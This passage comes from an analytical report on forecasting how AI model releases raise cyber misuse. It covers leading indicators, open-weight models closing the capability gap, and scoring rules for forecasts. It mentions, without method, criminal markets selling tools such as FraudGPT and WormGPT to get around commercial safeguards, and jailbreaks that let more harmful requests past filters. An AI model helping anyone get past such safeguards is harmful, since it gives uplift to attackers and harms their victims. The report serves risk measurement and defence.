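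Safeguards make forecasting harder because two equally capable models can provide very different uplift to offenders. A company can also change its safeguards after the release, as X did with Grok. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the yearly harm from a model as capable as Mythos Preview under several release conditions, assuming existing yearly harm of $100 billion, $500 billion or $1 trillion. It treats the extra attacks as a fraction of existing ones, so the estimate for each condition also varies tenfold. It also warns that the number of attacks may come to depend on AI capabilities rather than the number of attackers. Past numbers of attackers would then be a poor basis for a forecast.

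When launches overlap, forecasters can't easily tell which one caused a break, so the record of past effects contains errors too. A forecaster can also easily count the same risk several times. Suppose companies launch twelve major models in a year, and she gives each a 30% chance of raising misuse by half. Each launch then raises expected misuse by 15%, and all twelve multiply it by 1.15¹², or more than five. Unless she expects misuse to grow that fast, her probabilities are too high.

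### Possible leading indicators

A leading indicator could help the forecaster to distinguish dangerous releases from ordinary ones. Four seem worth measuring.

| Indicator | What to measure | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | Success on a fixed set of attack tasks, with the same tools and budget for every model | AI companies and government testers |
| Demand in criminal markets | Sales and prices of stolen AI accounts and models without safeguards | Market operators, police, security companies and researchers who monitor the markets |
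| Open-weight models catching up | Months until an open-weight model matches a closed one on the same tests | Anyone able to run both models |
| Blocked attempts | Harmful requests per million, and the share that get past safeguards | AI companies |

Capability tests give the earliest warning because companies and government institutes can run them before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes automated tests, expert attempts to elicit harmful help, and uplift trials. Automated tests are cheap to run but capture little of the back-and-forth between a real offender and a model.

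Test results have also been hard to forecast. Help Net Security describes AISI's estimates of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Newer models then exceeded the earlier projections.

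Better test results also don't translate directly into misuse. According to AISI, models progressed from completing apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to completing some expert-level tasks in 2025. Over the same period, yearly additions to CISA's list rose by only about a third. A forecast that exploitation would rise as fast as capability would have been far too high.

Criminal markets could reveal what offenders want. Recorded Future's *Emerging AI Threats* notes that these markets sell tools such as FraudGPT and WormGPT to people who lack the skill to get around the safeguards of commercial models. An advertisement shows only that somebody hopes to sell a tool, so completed sales would be better evidence of demand. If stolen AI accounts became cheaper after a release, offenders might have lost interest or thieves might have stolen more accounts, and an analyst would need sales figures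 as well as prices to tell which.

The progress of open-weight models has been the best guide so far to access dates. In June 2026, an AISI official said open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). In July, AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten. It found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on long ones. GLM-5.2 therefore did not give offenders a model as capable as Mythos Preview, although Cisco Talos had listed it as a sign that open models had reached the frontier.

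The July estimate could soon be checked against an actual release. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot released Kimi in October and its weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a slightly longer gap using a different index and another model, GLM-5.3.

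A gap of four to seven months would have put the release of an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. That range is useful for planning defences but too wide to set a weekly hazard. The August rise in CISA's list falls just inside it, but any three-month range will include many unrelated breaks. The forecaster can raise the hazard more sharply once a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, because that date is known exactly. Even then, offenders need time and powerful computers to use the model.

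Blocked attempts could show a rise in criminal interest before it leads to successful abuse, but their number can mislead. Suppose offenders make 1,000 harmful requests a week and safeguards block 99% of them, so 10 succeed. If a new jailbreak lowers that share to 98%, successes double to 20, while blocked requests fall only from 990 to 980. A company therefore also has to estimate how many harmful requests get through, for example by having people review a random sample. Changes in detectors and traffic can distort these figures too. To follow offenders who use several models, companies would have to pool their figures.

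The forecaster can turn any of these indicators into a hazard if she knows how often it gave a warning before past breaks and when no break followed. Suppose an indicator rises before 60% of releases that cause a break and 20% of those that don't. A rise then triples the odds of a break, raising the chance from 17% to 38%. If the indicator doesn't rise, the chance falls to 9%. With so few past breaks, the 60% and 20% would be rough estimates.

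### Scoring anticipation

A forecaster can show that she anticipated a break only if she publishes her forecast before the release. It should name the data series, the access date and the period it covers, and give a probability for each possible count. She should also define a break in advance, for example as an average over the next 13 weeks that is at least 25% above the average of the previous 26. Otherwise, she could later choose whichever series or date made her look right.

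The baseline for comparison is a persistence forecast. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, notes that such simple forecasts are "often difficult to beat" after a break. The comparison should use a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. One such rule is the logarithmic score. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual count, so higher scores are better.

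The table applies this rule to the first week of the earlier example. The persistence forecast is a Poisson distribution with an average of 20. The release forecast gives a 30% chance that the average is 30.

| Count in the first week | Persistence forecast | Release forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.42 | −2.72 | −0.29 |
| 30 | −4.79 | −3.59 | +1.20 |

Averaged over all possible counts, the release forecast scores about 1.55 better than persistence when there is a break and about 0.16 worse when there isn't. It will therefore beat persistence in the long run if more than about 9% of such releases cause a break of this size. Because a forecaster who puts the risk at 30% could beat persistence even if the true rate were much lower, she should also compare her forecast with one that uses 10% or 20%.

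Forecasts for the first weeks after a release need a separate score, because a forecaster who ignored the release calendar will have caught up after about three weeks. Averaging scores over a whole year would hide most of the difference between that forecaster and one who used the calendar.

A fair persistence forecast should be as wide as its past errors justify. If reports come in campaigns and the baseline ignores this, almost any wider forecast will beat it, even if its author anticipated nothing. The release forecast can also be too narrow. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) tested 28 forecasts of changing shares during a break in 2020 and early 2021. Both models that allowed for the break did much better than the one that didn't. But the model that treated the break as instantaneous gave intervals that were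 too narrow, because the real change was gradual. The study used the energy score, which can evaluate forecasts of several shares at once and would suit a change in the mix of abuses.

Decision-makers also need to know how often a forecaster's warnings were right. Suppose 6 of 24 releases cause a break. A forecaster who warns at every release catches all six but raises 18 false alarms, while one who issues eight warnings and catches four breaks raises only four false alarms. Which record is better depends on how much harm a missed break does compared with a needless precaution. The record should also include any safeguards that a company tightened after a warning, since the change may have prevented a break.

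Building such a record will take years. Even if 30% is exactly right, the forecaster would need about 50 releases before her average first-week score was two standard errors better than persistence, which would take about eight years at six major releases a year. She could build the record sooner by forecasting several kinds of abuse at each release, although the results would not be fully independent.
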